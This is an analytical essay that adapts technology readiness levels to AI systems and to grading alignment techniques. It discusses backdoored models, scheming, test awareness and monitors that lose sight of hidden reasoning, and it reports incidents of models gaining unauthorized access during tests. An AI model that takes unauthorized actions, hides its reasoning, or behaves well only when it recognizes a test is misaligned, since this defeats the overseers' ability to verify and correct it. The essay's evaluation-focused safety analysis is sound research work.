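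Olechowski and colleagues interviewed practitioners about their problems with readiness levels. The semi-structured interviews took place at seven organizations: NASA, Raytheon, BP, the aircraft maker Bombardier, the equipment maker John Deere, the power company Alstom, and Google, where they spoke to hardware engineers. They also read the organizations' guidelines when they could get them. They sorted the problems into 15 challenges, seven about the complexity of systems, six about planning and reviews, and two about the validity of the grades.

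Many of the complaints were about how a technology connects to the rest of a system. A technology manager with 18 years in the industry at BP blamed poor management of interfaces for many of the big mistakes they had seen. An Alstom engineer said that a technology isn't ready "unless it integrates with what's around it", but the company had not found a way to include this in its procedures. John Deere's engineers tried Sauser's SRL on a project and gave it up. "We started working on the math and it didn't work," they said. A NASA technologist said that nobody had produced a useful grade for whole systems, though everybody wanted one.

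Interviews at seven organizations can identify problems but not rank them by importance. *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016) followed up with an international survey, mostly of members of INCOSE, the systems engineers' society. Respondents saw 15 sets of five challenges and picked the most and least critical in each set. A challenge's score was its "most critical" votes minus its "least critical" votes, divided by the number of people who had answered every question (113), and could range from −5 to 5.

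| Challenge | Score |
|---|---|
| Integrating components into a system | 1.83 |
| Maturity of the interfaces | 1.47 |
| Changed components or environment | 1.30 |
| Maturity of the system as a whole | 0.88 |
| Subjectivity of the grades | 0.15 |
| Including readiness in technology roadmaps | −1.47 |
| Displaying the results visually | −2.67 |

The four highest-scoring items all concern the system rather than the individual technology. Subjectivity, which includes the temptation to inflate a grade, ranked ninth of 15, though the middle scores were too close together and too varied to rank reliably.

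The sample probably exaggerates integration's lead. Connecting parts is a large share of a systems engineer's job, and 61 percent of usable responses came from aerospace and defense. The researchers sent the survey to about 5,370 INCOSE members and also posted it online, but received only 190 responses. People unhappy with readiness levels may have been more willing to spend 20 minutes on the survey. But the order of the top four and bottom two stayed the same however the researchers divided the respondents, and the interview findings were similar.

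### Reading the number with its evidence

Olechowski and colleagues suggest first asking whether a system needs a single measure of maturity. Kujawski proposed counting how many technologies and connections are at each level, or reporting the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL side by side. His three-part example would then be reported as "6, 1" instead of 0.52, making the low IRL easy to see. He conceded that neither method estimates cost or delay.

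Britain's Ministry of Defence also uses the name "system readiness level", but its version produces what Bilbro and Yang call a "signature" instead of one figure. It records progress separately for disciplines such as training and safety, which often mature at different rates. The ministry tried integration readiness levels but later rejected them. BP's managers received a chart of more than 500 components that showed how many were at each TRL and whether the remaining development would be easy, moderate or hard. With such a chart, they could have seen that the blowout preventer's valves were immature but easy to fix.

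A TRL remains useful as a short label for evidence that the reader can look up. For the ice vehicle's tracks, the entry might read: "TRL 4. Sample strips flexed as predicted at room temperature. Cracking in extreme cold is the likely failure. Full-size tests would take nine months and $6 million. Nobody has yet fitted the tracks to the chassis." An official can challenge any of those statements or ask what happens if the rubber cracks, but can't tell from the "4" alone whether the tracks need testing in a cold chamber or a new kind of rubber.

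## Readiness scales for AI systems, including alignment as a condition

The TRL entry for the ice vehicle's tracks stays accurate as long as nobody changes the rubber, because rubber behaves much the same from one test to the next. A learned model (software whose behavior comes from training on data instead of rules a programmer wrote) doesn't behave as consistently. Several groups have therefore adapted readiness levels to AI, and one of them made alignment a condition for deployment.

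### Why a learned model strains the scale

Suppose the ice vehicle uses a learned model to estimate ice thickness from radar echoes. Engineers train the model on winter ice, then drive a prototype across 500 kilometers of Arctic winter ice, and it works. The model appears to be at TRL 7, because a prototype has worked in its operational environment. In May, a film of meltwater covers the ice. The model has never processed echoes from wet ice, and it estimates a thickness of one meter where the ice is only 20 centimeters thick.

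In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) warn that a model's failures depend on the situation and are hard to anticipate, whereas mechanical systems usually fail in predictable, repeatable ways.

Engineers can't test rubber at every temperature, but they have a theory of how it stiffens as it cools. NASA's criteria depend on such theories because they require test results to agree with predictions. Developers of a large neural network rarely have a comparable theory of how it will respond to unfamiliar inputs. Without one, even a thousand successful tests are good evidence only about inputs similar to those tested.

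If engineers fix the fault by retraining the model on spring ice, its winter readings may get worse, and the retrained model is not the one that earned TRL 7. NASA also lowers the level of proven hardware when its design changes, but a team might retrain a deployed model every month. A single assessment before a milestone gate can't test those later versions or monitor the system in use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the Air Force, backed a recommendation to keep testing through deployment, training and maintenance, and to monitor systems while they run.

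### Lavin's levels for machine learning

The engineer Alexander Lavin and his colleagues built these repeated tests into the scale. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) presented a short first version, and *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) expanded it. The levels run from 0 to 9 and apply to a model, a data pipeline or a piece of software. A whole system takes the level of its least mature part.

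| Level | Stage | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | A sound mathematical idea and a research plan |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Reproducible results in a realistic simulation |
| 3 | System development | Well-designed, tested and documented prototype code |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Useful results on real data from the intended use |
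| 5 | Capability | A working module of a larger application |
| 6 | Application development | Product-quality code that meets privacy and security rules |
| 7 | Integration | Passed tests of critical scenarios within existing systems |
| 8 | Mission-ready | The final form, checked against every requirement |
| 9 | Deployment | Continuous monitoring of data and performance |

Each level ends with a review in which a panel either lets the technology advance or lists the work that remains. At level 0 the head of the research team is the only reviewer, while the level 8 panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Lavin and colleagues want the level 5 review to be difficult because passing it commits resources to turning research into a product, much as Milestone B commits money to developing a weapon.

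Unlike NASA, "Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems" treats moving down the scale, which it calls a "switchback", as a normal part of development. A panel may send a technology back because its tests have gaps, or a team may return to research after discovering a problem. If anyone changes a component of a deployed system, the system must go back to level 7 or earlier. The retrained ice model would therefore have to pass its critical scenarios again, including the winter ones.

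Lavin and colleagues describe using this process on software that inspects metal surfaces for defects. Data varied so much between deployment settings that it upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects. Returning from level 9 to level 4 helped the team use this feedback, and they added a check for the problem to their automated tests. The case shows how a switchback works, but Lavin and colleagues, who developed the framework, chose the example themselves and didn't compare their projects with similar ones that skipped the process. Their framework also requires an ethics checklist throughout development, but it sets no separate alignment standard that a system must meet to advance.

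### AI Watch: readiness against generality

*AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), from the European Commission program of the same name, kept the nine ordinary levels but plotted each technology's readiness against its generality, meaning the range of tasks and conditions it can handle. Robot vacuum cleaners that only vacuumed floors were at TRL 9, but a robot that could also pick up objects, clean walls and work around pets would have been at a much lower level.

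For each technology, the researchers ordered versions by generality, with each able to do everything the previous one could and more. Readiness usually fell as generality rose. They suggested that a steep fall might mean basic research was missing, while a flat line at middle readiness levels might mean the remaining obstacles were safety, usability or public expectations.

Their second edition, by Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, divided facial recognition into five versions.

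| What the system must do | TRL in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Confirm a cooperative person's identity from a good photo | 9 |
| Find a person in a database under controlled conditions | 9 |
| Do so in crowds, poor light or at awkward angles | 5–9 |
| Do so equally reliably for people of every age, sex and race | 3–5 |
| Do so when a medical mask covers much of the face | 1–4 |

A buyer who knew only that facial recognition had reached TRL 9 could have installed it in a railway station where it often misidentified passengers.

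AI Watch grades the best system that any team or company has built, on the grounds that competitors copy digital technology quickly. A technology can therefore be at TRL 9 even if some products that use it are poor. There is also no standard scale of generality. The researchers made one for each technology, so the third level for facial recognition isn't comparable to the third level for machine translation.

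The ratings also become outdated quickly. The 2022 edition's ratings, which are now obsolete, put language models at TRL 3 to 5 for tasks that combined text with images and other inputs, and at TRL 1 to 3 for advanced reasoning and common sense.

Later scales have mostly added conditions or focused on one field. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) list several in *RAIL*, including one for clinical AI and an eleven-level scale on which developers must define the problem and audit the data before they start building. Medical researchers have also used adapted levels to compare published work. In *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a systematic review, two reviewers graded each study separately and chose the lower level when the study gave too little detail to decide. They noted that the levels were independent of scientific quality, so an early-stage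 study could still be excellent.

### The AI Readiness Level

*A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) proposed the AI Readiness Level for national security systems. To advance, a system must meet minimum standards in five areas, including alignment, in addition to providing ordinary TRL evidence. According to Vasquez and colleagues, Browne, Pike and Bailey interviewed defense experts, who considered the ordinary TRL ineffective for AI. The interviews are evidence that practitioners are dissatisfied with the old scale, but they don't show that the new one predicts failures any better.

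In 2025, Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, developed the five conditions further for combat systems.

| Condition | What it requires | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The system's goals and behavior stay within commanders' intent, ethical limits and rules of engagement | Attempts to provoke forbidden actions |
| Justified confidence | Test results support trusting the system at an acceptable risk | Error rates in varied and hostile conditions |
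| Governance | People can oversee and correct the system throughout its life | Version records, audits, monitoring and a way to shut it down |
| Data readiness | The training and test data represent the mission | Coverage of terrain, weather and enemy tactics |
| Human readiness | Operators know when to rely on the system and when to intervene | Training records and field exercises |

The ice model would fail on data readiness if an assessor noticed that every training image came from winter. Engineers would then know to collect spring images before anyone drove onto spring ice. But the condition helps only if someone thinks to check whether the data cover spring, just as a program tests a critical technology only if someone has listed it.

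Vasquez and colleagues report that in the 2024 case studies, systems at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 on the new scale. Browne and colleagues describe the systems they graded as hypothetical, so the scores illustrate how far the two scales can differ, but not how often real products fall short or whether products with low scores cause more accidents.

### What it takes to pass on alignment

Browne and Bailey define alignment as how closely a system's objectives, behavior and outputs match what its human commanders intend and permit. Their example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area until it finds a target. It must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires, and look only for targets it is authorized to attack. Red teams, whose job is to make a system misbehave, would test it in many scenarios, and it would fail if it took a single forbidden action.

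They suggest that a program might set the threshold at no violations of certain constraints in "extensive testing". They don't specify how much testing counts as extensive, and the amount matters. Suppose the ice vehicle's route planner must never enter a closed wildlife reserve, and it completes 3,000 test trips without doing so. If its true violation rate were one in 1,000 trips, the chance of a clean record would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the army could be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But a fleet making 50,000 trips a year could still enter the reserve dozens of times. The calculation also assumes that the test trips are independent and resemble real ones, and engineers have particular reason to doubt the second assumption with a learned model.

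More testing can't settle every dispute about alignment, because alignment is "partly a normative judgment", as Browne and Bailey admit. Suppose the army forbids the vehicle to cross ice thinner than 40 centimeters. A stranded patrol needs medicine, the only route crosses 38 centimeters of ice, and the planner refuses to go. One officer calls this aligned because the planner obeyed its limit. Another disagrees because the commander obviously wanted the medicine delivered. The officers disagree about whether the vehicle passed, even though they agree about everything it did. Assessors of ordinary hardware also use judgment, for example in choosing a relevant environment, but once they have chosen it, a test can show whether the tracks crack.

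Browne and Bailey add that complete assurance is arguably impossible, especially in an open-ended environment, and that strict constraints can make a system less effective. They prefer to err on the side of caution because misaligned behavior could be catastrophic.

Browne and Bailey allow exceptions to their gates. They write that a low score on alignment or confidence "should be a show-stopper", but that an urgent need might justify deploying a system that only partly meets one of the conditions, provided leaders know about the shortfall and take steps to limit the risk. This resembles the old Milestone B waiver, except that leaders wouldn't have to explain it to Congress. Browne and Bailey also want independent evaluators to do the grading, partly to counter developers' optimism.

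The framework also covers only narrow AI that does specific tasks under human supervision, such as recognizing targets or planning routes, and excludes artificial general intelligence. For a route planner, a development program can at least list most of the forbidden actions. Such a list would be much harder to write for a general-purpose assistant that can write software, send messages and spend money.

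### RAIL: language models as assessors

Assigning levels by hand takes experts a long time, and they often disagree. In August 2026, Vasquez and colleagues tried to automate the work with a system called RAIL. They first combined Lavin's levels, the AI Watch definitions and a 2019 model of data readiness into a nine-level scale. Like Browne's scale, it is called an AI Readiness Level, but its six extra conditions are different. These conditions cover the definition of the task, the existence, quality and legality of the data, expert knowledge, and the learning method, but not alignment.

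RAIL grades a written description of a project. It uses one language model in several roles, each with its own instructions. In the first role, the model proposes a level, ℓ, from the most realistic setting in which the technology has worked. In six others, it looks for an admitted gap in one of the six conditions and sets a cap, c, of 9 for no gap, or 6 or 4 depending on how serious the gap is. Ordinary program code then takes the lowest value:

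Level = min(ℓ, c₁, c₂, …, c₆, ρ)

The last term, ρ, is 7 if the field is regulated and the description mentions no certification, and 9 otherwise. In its final role, the model reviews the result and may lower but not raise it. The researchers kept the minimum rule in code so that an impressive experiment couldn't lead the model to overlook a serious gap.

They tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one institute and compared it with a single request to the same model.

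| Scale | Method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRL | Single request | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| AI Watch version | Single request | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Combined scale | Single request | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Combined scale | RAIL | 4.5 | 3–5 |

With the AI Watch version, the model rated six of the ten theses at TRL 7, the level for a prototype in its operational environment. One of the six had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. The model gave it TRL 7 even though its own output included the caveat that one object was weak evidence of wider ability.

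RAIL and a single request using the same scale gave the same rating to eight of ten theses. RAIL rated the other two 4 instead of 5. One of these was about detecting tomatoes. When the model checked only data quality, it found a sentence stating that the validation images were unevenly divided between categories, which it had missed when judging everything at once. RAIL took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 for the single request.

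No human expert graded the theses, so the lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Student projects seldom reach TRL 7, which makes the AI Watch results look inflated, but that doesn't show whether the tomato thesis deserved a 4 or a 5. The researchers acknowledge that they used only ten documents, one model and one random seed. Because the same model plays every role, the roles share its blind spots and are less independent than a panel of different people. The caps could also have been set differently. If a serious gap limited a project to 5 instead of 4, the tomato thesis would have kept its 5.

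RAIL also ignores any condition that a description doesn't mention. The researchers chose this rule because RAIL grades projects only from written descriptions, which may leave out conditions that the projects meet. But the tomato thesis lost a level because its author admitted a flaw, and it would have kept its 5 without that admission. If funding depended on the grade, applicants would soon learn to leave out their projects' flaws.

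### Grading a system and grading a technique

An AI system can pass an alignment test without engineers being able to tell from the result which technique worked. Suppose they use two methods to keep the ice vehicle off thin ice. They train its route planner to prefer routes that experienced drivers rated as safe, and they add a fixed rule in ordinary code that stops the vehicle whenever the ice is thinner than 40 centimeters. The vehicle passes the test by completing 3,000 trips without crossing thin ice.

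Another team wants to use the same training method for a cargo drone that has no equivalent of the fixed rule. The vehicle's pass is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. According to the logs, the rule stopped the vehicle on 60 trips, and without it the training would have failed on 2 percent of trips. The vehicle's grade was still correct, because the army needs the whole vehicle to stay off thin ice, whichever part keeps it off. Browne and Bailey likewise accept either training or fixed rules as a way to constrain a model.

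To grade the training method itself, engineers would have to name the failure it should prevent, compare versions of the same system trained with and without the method, and repeat the comparison on other systems. A good result would still not show that any particular system is ready. The cargo drone, for example, could be trained with an excellent method and still fail because its operators had never learned to take control.

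Because some alignment techniques are tests, the distinction also affects how much anyone can trust an alignment grade. If a red team regularly misses a certain kind of violation, systems that commit it will score too high, however strict the threshold. Browne and Bailey expect standard tests of alignment to emerge, as penetration tests did in cybersecurity. Until then, an assessor may have to grade a system's alignment with a test that has not been graded for reliability.

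## Can alignment techniques be graded by readiness?

Nobody appears to have published a worked-out readiness scale for alignment techniques. The idea comes up mainly in a remark in *AGI Safety*, a 2024 textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. He writes that a solution to alignment should keep working as AI systems become more capable, hold up in new situations and under attack, and cost little enough that developers will use it. It should also be achievable with current or foreseeable technology. On this last requirement, he says that most of the solutions he discusses have "very low Technology Readiness Levels". A footnote describes NASA's scale, but he doesn't assign a level to any technique.

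The nearest existing scales do not grade alignment techniques. Browne and Bailey grade a whole military system, and Vasquez and colleagues grade AI projects without considering alignment. *Benchmark Readiness Level*, a short, undated forum post by Thomas Kwa, comes closer. It adapts NASA's scale to tests of safety-related properties, such as a model's hacking ability or its tendency to cheat on tasks. At level 4, a test exists but may measure the wrong skill. At level 6, the test is highly valid, and at level 9, it would be accurate even for a superintelligent system that might be trying to deceive its testers.

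The post gives "misaligned goals" as an example of level 2, which means researchers have defined the property in measurable terms but have not yet observed it, even in artificial settings. If that is roughly right, it also limits how highly techniques can be graded, because engineers can't show that a method removes misaligned goals without a reliable way to detect them.

### Martin's scale of difficulty

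*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) presents a well-known scale based on a suggestion by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, that alignment could turn out to be anything from very easy to impossible. Each level describes what would be sufficient to align an AI system powerful enough to transform society. The scale is easy to mistake for a readiness scale because it lists alignment techniques in order, but its levels represent how difficult alignment could be.

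| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training with sensible instructions |
| 2 | Training on human feedback |
| 3 | Adding feedback from an AI that simulates human judgments |
| 4 | Methods that help people supervise work they can't judge unaided |
| 5 | AI systems that research better methods of supervision |
| 6 | Supervision that also inspects the model's internal workings |
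| 7 | Experiments on contained, misaligned models to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how models generalize |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing |

Martin's levels describe how hard the alignment problem is, while a TRL describes what engineers have demonstrated about a method, so the two rank techniques in nearly opposite orders. Training on human feedback is near the bottom of Martin's scale because it would be enough only if alignment is easy, but it is the most widely used technique on the list. A theory of generalization is at level 8, but nobody has developed one that can be tested.

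A developer would need to know both how mature a technique is and how hard the alignment problem is, because a mature technique won't work if the problem is too hard for it. Martin judged in 2023 that GPT-4 needed techniques between levels 2 and 3, which developers were already using, and suggested that its successor might need level 5. These were guesses, since nobody knows how hard alignment is.

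Even the order of the levels is in dispute. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that instructing a model might work in some cases where human feedback failed, because feedback rewards a model for outputs that fool people. Martin agreed that feedback could be worse than instructions if alignment is hard, but thought it was better if alignment is easy. Readiness grades avoid this particular dispute, because two people who disagree about how hard alignment will be can still agree on which tests a method has passed.

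### What grades would be good for

Readiness grades could give funders and developers a shared language for describing how far an alignment technique has progressed. The UK AI Security Institute organizes the alignment research it funds by problem and research agenda. One such problem is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. These categories show what a project is about but not how developed its method is. A funder with one proposal for a mathematical proof and another for a field trial could use grades to decide what each should deliver and to estimate what the next stage would cost.

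A grade would also have to state where the evidence came from. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, recommend something similar without using readiness levels. They want every claim about alignment to say whether the evidence concerns a model, its responses, its interactions with users, or a deployed system. They write the behavior of a deployed system as

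B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory and tools), and C is the context, including the users and their supervisors. Suppose two hospitals use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug directly to the model, and the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines first. The two systems behave differently, and no test of M alone could reveal it. NASA's distinction between a laboratory and an operational environment serves the same purpose.

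The other main use would be a rule against depending on unproven methods. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, calls measures against the most serious AI risks "nascent" and describes their known limitations in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent manage its servers, and its safety argument depends on a monitor at TRL 4. Under a rule that requires TRL 6, the company could wait and test the monitor, or take an off-ramp by limiting the agent to suggestions that an engineer must approve. Without the rule, a manager might approve the agent because the monitor had worked in a demonstration.

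Relying on an inadequate alignment technique can be worse than having none. Martin warns that such a technique can make a model appear aligned for a while, hiding misbehavior that would otherwise have alerted its developers.

### The problem of the future model

Suppose a company plans to train a much more capable model next year and wants to know which alignment technique it can depend on. The main objection to readiness grades is that no technique could earn a high grade by then:

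1. To rise above TRL 4, a technique needs evidence from a relevant environment.
2. For a technique meant to align a more capable model, the relevant environment includes such a model, perhaps one that can distinguish tests from real use.
3. No such model is available before the company has to choose its technique.
4. Therefore, no technique can earn a high grade in time.

The argument wouldn't hold if a technique could reach TRL 5 or 6 without evidence from a relevant environment, but the company would learn little from such a grade. NASA didn't make that exception even for the droplet radiator, which has to fly to reach TRL 6.

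#### Does the relevant environment have to include the future model?

Greater capability may be one of the conditions most likely to make an alignment technique fail. Segerie warns that a model might suddenly become unmanageable above some capability threshold, for example if it became able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Techniques that worked below the threshold could then fail.

Each grade could be tied to a generation of models, so that a technique might be at TRL 7 for this year's models and have no grade yet for next year's. NASA already lowers the level of proven hardware when its environment changes. A study by Vishwarupe and colleagues suggests that grades should be at least this specific. They tried four kinds of scaffolding on three leading models and had trained assessors rate 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffolding each one used. A prompt that told the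 model to help users check its answers raised one model's rating to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. The experiment tested a prompt rather than a training method, but it shows that success with one model may not transfer even to another model of the same period.

Tying grades to a generation of models makes them accurate, but much of the objection still stands, because the company wanted a grade for next year's model. Whether this year's grade helps depends on how different the next model is. If capability grows in small steps, a technique that has worked on five successive models will probably work on the sixth, and any failure may be mild enough to correct. A jump in capability could make the earlier grades misleading. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that some techniques are especially vulnerable to a jump because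 they use one generation to supervise the next.

#### Is the future model really unavailable?

A developer can test an alignment technique on a new model after training it and before releasing it, much as a navy can test the first ship of a class after building it and before putting it into service. A readiness rule could therefore work as a gate on release even if it couldn't work as a gate on training, when the model doesn't yet exist.

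A gate on release would come too late for some risks. Segerie argues that an extremely persuasive model could be dangerous during training, and developers also use models internally before release. Tests can also go wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, because an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

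Researchers can also build a model with a known flaw to reproduce one dangerous behavior without the capabilities of a future system, much as engineers use a thermal vacuum chamber to reproduce some of the conditions of space on the ground. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a "backdoor" that made a model misbehave whenever its prompt contained a particular trigger. They then trained the model on human feedback, on examples of good behavior, and on inputs designed to provoke bad behavior. These three standard techniques could fail to remove the backdoor even when combined.

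Tests on models with planted flaws give stronger grounds for withholding a high grade from a technique than for awarding one. If a technique can't remove a flaw that researchers planted and know how to trigger, there is little reason to expect it to remove a hidden flaw of the same kind. A technique that does remove the planted flaw might still fail on one that arises naturally in training, which could be harder to remove.

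Martin suggests a more ambitious use for these experiments. Researchers would study misaligned models to learn general rules about how misalignment arises, then rely on those rules for more powerful systems. NASA uses ground tests in much the same way. Researchers don't yet have a theory that correctly predicts how training will change successive generations of models. If they did, they would have some basis for grading a technique before the next generation existed.

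Models already in use also provide operational evidence. Anthropic attributed its 2026 incidents partly to security failures and partly to two alignment problems, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both in earlier reports on its models. The incidents therefore show that its training had not eliminated these problems under realistic conditions, although the models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking. But operational evidence arrives only after people start using a model, and it includes only the failures they notice.

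#### Models that can recognize a test

Test awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is harder to deal with. Rubber at −45°C behaves the same in a cold chamber as on sea ice, but a model that recognizes a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards. Segerie writes that current techniques can't establish whether a highly capable model is aligned or only behaving well until it has an opportunity not to. He considers capabilities easier to test, because a model that fails at a task even after further training for it probably lacks the ability.

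For a test-aware model, a relevant environment has to be one the model can't distinguish from real use. Wentworth argued in reply to Martin that if researchers could contain a dangerous model, test it without its noticing and trust the result, they wouldn't need most of the other techniques, because they could see whether it misbehaved.

The objection therefore holds in a narrower form. Techniques can receive useful grades for current models, and tests on flawed models can expose weak techniques early. But no technique can receive a high grade for a much more capable, test-aware model before that model exists, and perhaps not immediately afterwards. A company that refused to train such a model until its alignment technique had reached TRL 6 for that model would never train it. People would disagree about whether that is a reason to reject the rule or to adopt it.

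### Three techniques graded

The grades below are the author's own and serve only as an exercise. No agency or company has assigned them. Each grade follows NASA's definitions and applies to a stated use.

#### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs. Engineers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Dung and Mai describe RLHF as a default ingredient in many developers' training. RLHF is at TRL 9 for making a chatbot more helpful and less offensive, since companies have used it this way in successful products for years.

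The author would grade RLHF at TRL 4 for preventing hidden misbehavior, because it failed the backdoor test, which was close to a relevant environment for this use. Dung and Mai also cite a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues further trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in many unrelated areas, and earlier training on human feedback hadn't prevented it. Someone favoring a higher grade could reply that both experiments involved deliberate interference, and that products trained with RLHF rarely do serious harm in ordinary use.

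A third possible use is to align models whose work is too advanced for people to judge. TRL 2 seems right for that use. Engineers can describe the application but have a clear reason to expect it to fail, because a person who can't tell whether a statement is true can't reliably reward true statements.

#### Anti-scheming training

Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint project with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about written principles before acting. One principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and another requires the model to report violations.

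The researchers measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The 26 evaluations included more than 180 test environments, built independently by different researchers and unlike the ones used in training. A separate OpenAI test used conversations representative of real use, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't.

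| Test | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | About 33-fold |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% | About 2-fold |

The much smaller improvement in realistic conversations is a warning sign, although OpenAI measured deception differently in that test and says the results aren't directly comparable. OpenAI doesn't fully understand the difference, but one possible explanation is test awareness, which increased after the anti-scheming training. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited a model's written reasoning to remove the idea that it was being tested, and less common when they added that idea.

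Awareness could distort the results. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10 percent of tasks when it doesn't recognize a test and never when it does. If it recognizes 20 percent of tests before training and 90 percent afterwards, the measured rate of covert action falls from 8 percent to 1 percent, even though the model would behave exactly as before in real use. For awareness alone to produce a 30-fold improvement in this way, the share of tests that the model fails to recognize would have to fall 30-fold. The training may therefore have had a real effect as well, and OpenAI claims only that awareness could explain some of the reduction.

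The author would assign this technique TRL 4 for preventing covert actions in those two models, because the researchers did not test the condition most likely to cause failure, in which a model is confident it isn't being tested. A more generous grader could choose TRL 6, because the researchers used complete, working models and a wide variety of unfamiliar tests. A stricter grader could choose TRL 3, because NASA's criteria require test results to agree with a prediction and OpenAI can't yet explain the conversation results.

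The grade wouldn't transfer to the models of late 2026, because OpenAI's method of checking for scheming relied on reading the models' written reasoning, which has become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Assessors would have to devise a new test and run it on the newer models.

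#### Interpretability-based monitoring

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity instead of only its outputs. A monitor built on their methods might raise an alarm when that activity suggests deception, even if the model's written reasoning appears harmless. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, announced in December 2026 that his team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now prioritizes research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

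According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The technique's grade therefore depends on its role. It could be at TRL 7 as an additional alarm, because a working version operates in its real setting and people can check whether each alarm was justified. In the author's judgment, it is at TRL 4 as the main safeguard, because that role requires it to miss very little.

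The monitor's misses are hard to count. Suppose it raises 50 alarms in a month and investigators confirm 40 of them. They know that 20 percent of the alarms were false, but not whether the monitor missed two cases or 2,000. Researchers could estimate the miss rate by using models with planted flaws, but the monitor might detect planted flaws more easily than natural ones. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, and adds that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

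#### Where graders would disagree

| Technique and use | Author's grade | Generous grade | Strict grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, for a helpful chatbot | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Human feedback, against hidden misbehavior | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Anti-scheming training, for o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Interpretability monitor, as an additional alarm | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Interpretability monitor, as the main safeguard | 4 | 5 | 3 |

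The generous and strict graders could accept every published test result and still assign levels three or four apart, mainly because they would disagree about whether a test environment was relevant. Hardware assessors have the same disagreement, for example about whether a rocket flight on Earth can stand in for a landing on Mars, but they can list the physical differences between the two settings. Nobody has a comparable list of the differences between a test and real use that affect a model's behavior.

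As with the ice vehicle's tracks, the record should give the reasons for the grade: "The technique is at TRL 4 for preventing covert actions in o3. The measured rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in unfamiliar tests, but test awareness also rose, and nobody has separated its effect from the technique's. Each new model needs a new assessment."

### Techniques that fail together

Developers don't expect any single technique to guarantee safety. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a plan to build "many largely-independent lines of defense", including interpretability audits, attempts to provoke bad behavior, and monitoring soon after release. The protection this provides depends on whether the defenses are independent, which grading each one separately wouldn't show.

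Dung and Mai illustrate the difference with ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the techniques always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still 10 percent, and the other nine add nothing. Real techniques probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, 1 percent of harmful actions get past both. If the second monitor misses half of the actions that the first one misses, 5 percent do.

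To find out which techniques might fail together, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. Training on human feedback was vulnerable to five:

- Capabilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps.
- A model learns to deceive early in its training.
- Narrow training on a bad task causes bad behavior in general.
- Judging a task is about as hard as doing it.
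- A model learns the wrong lesson from its alignment training.

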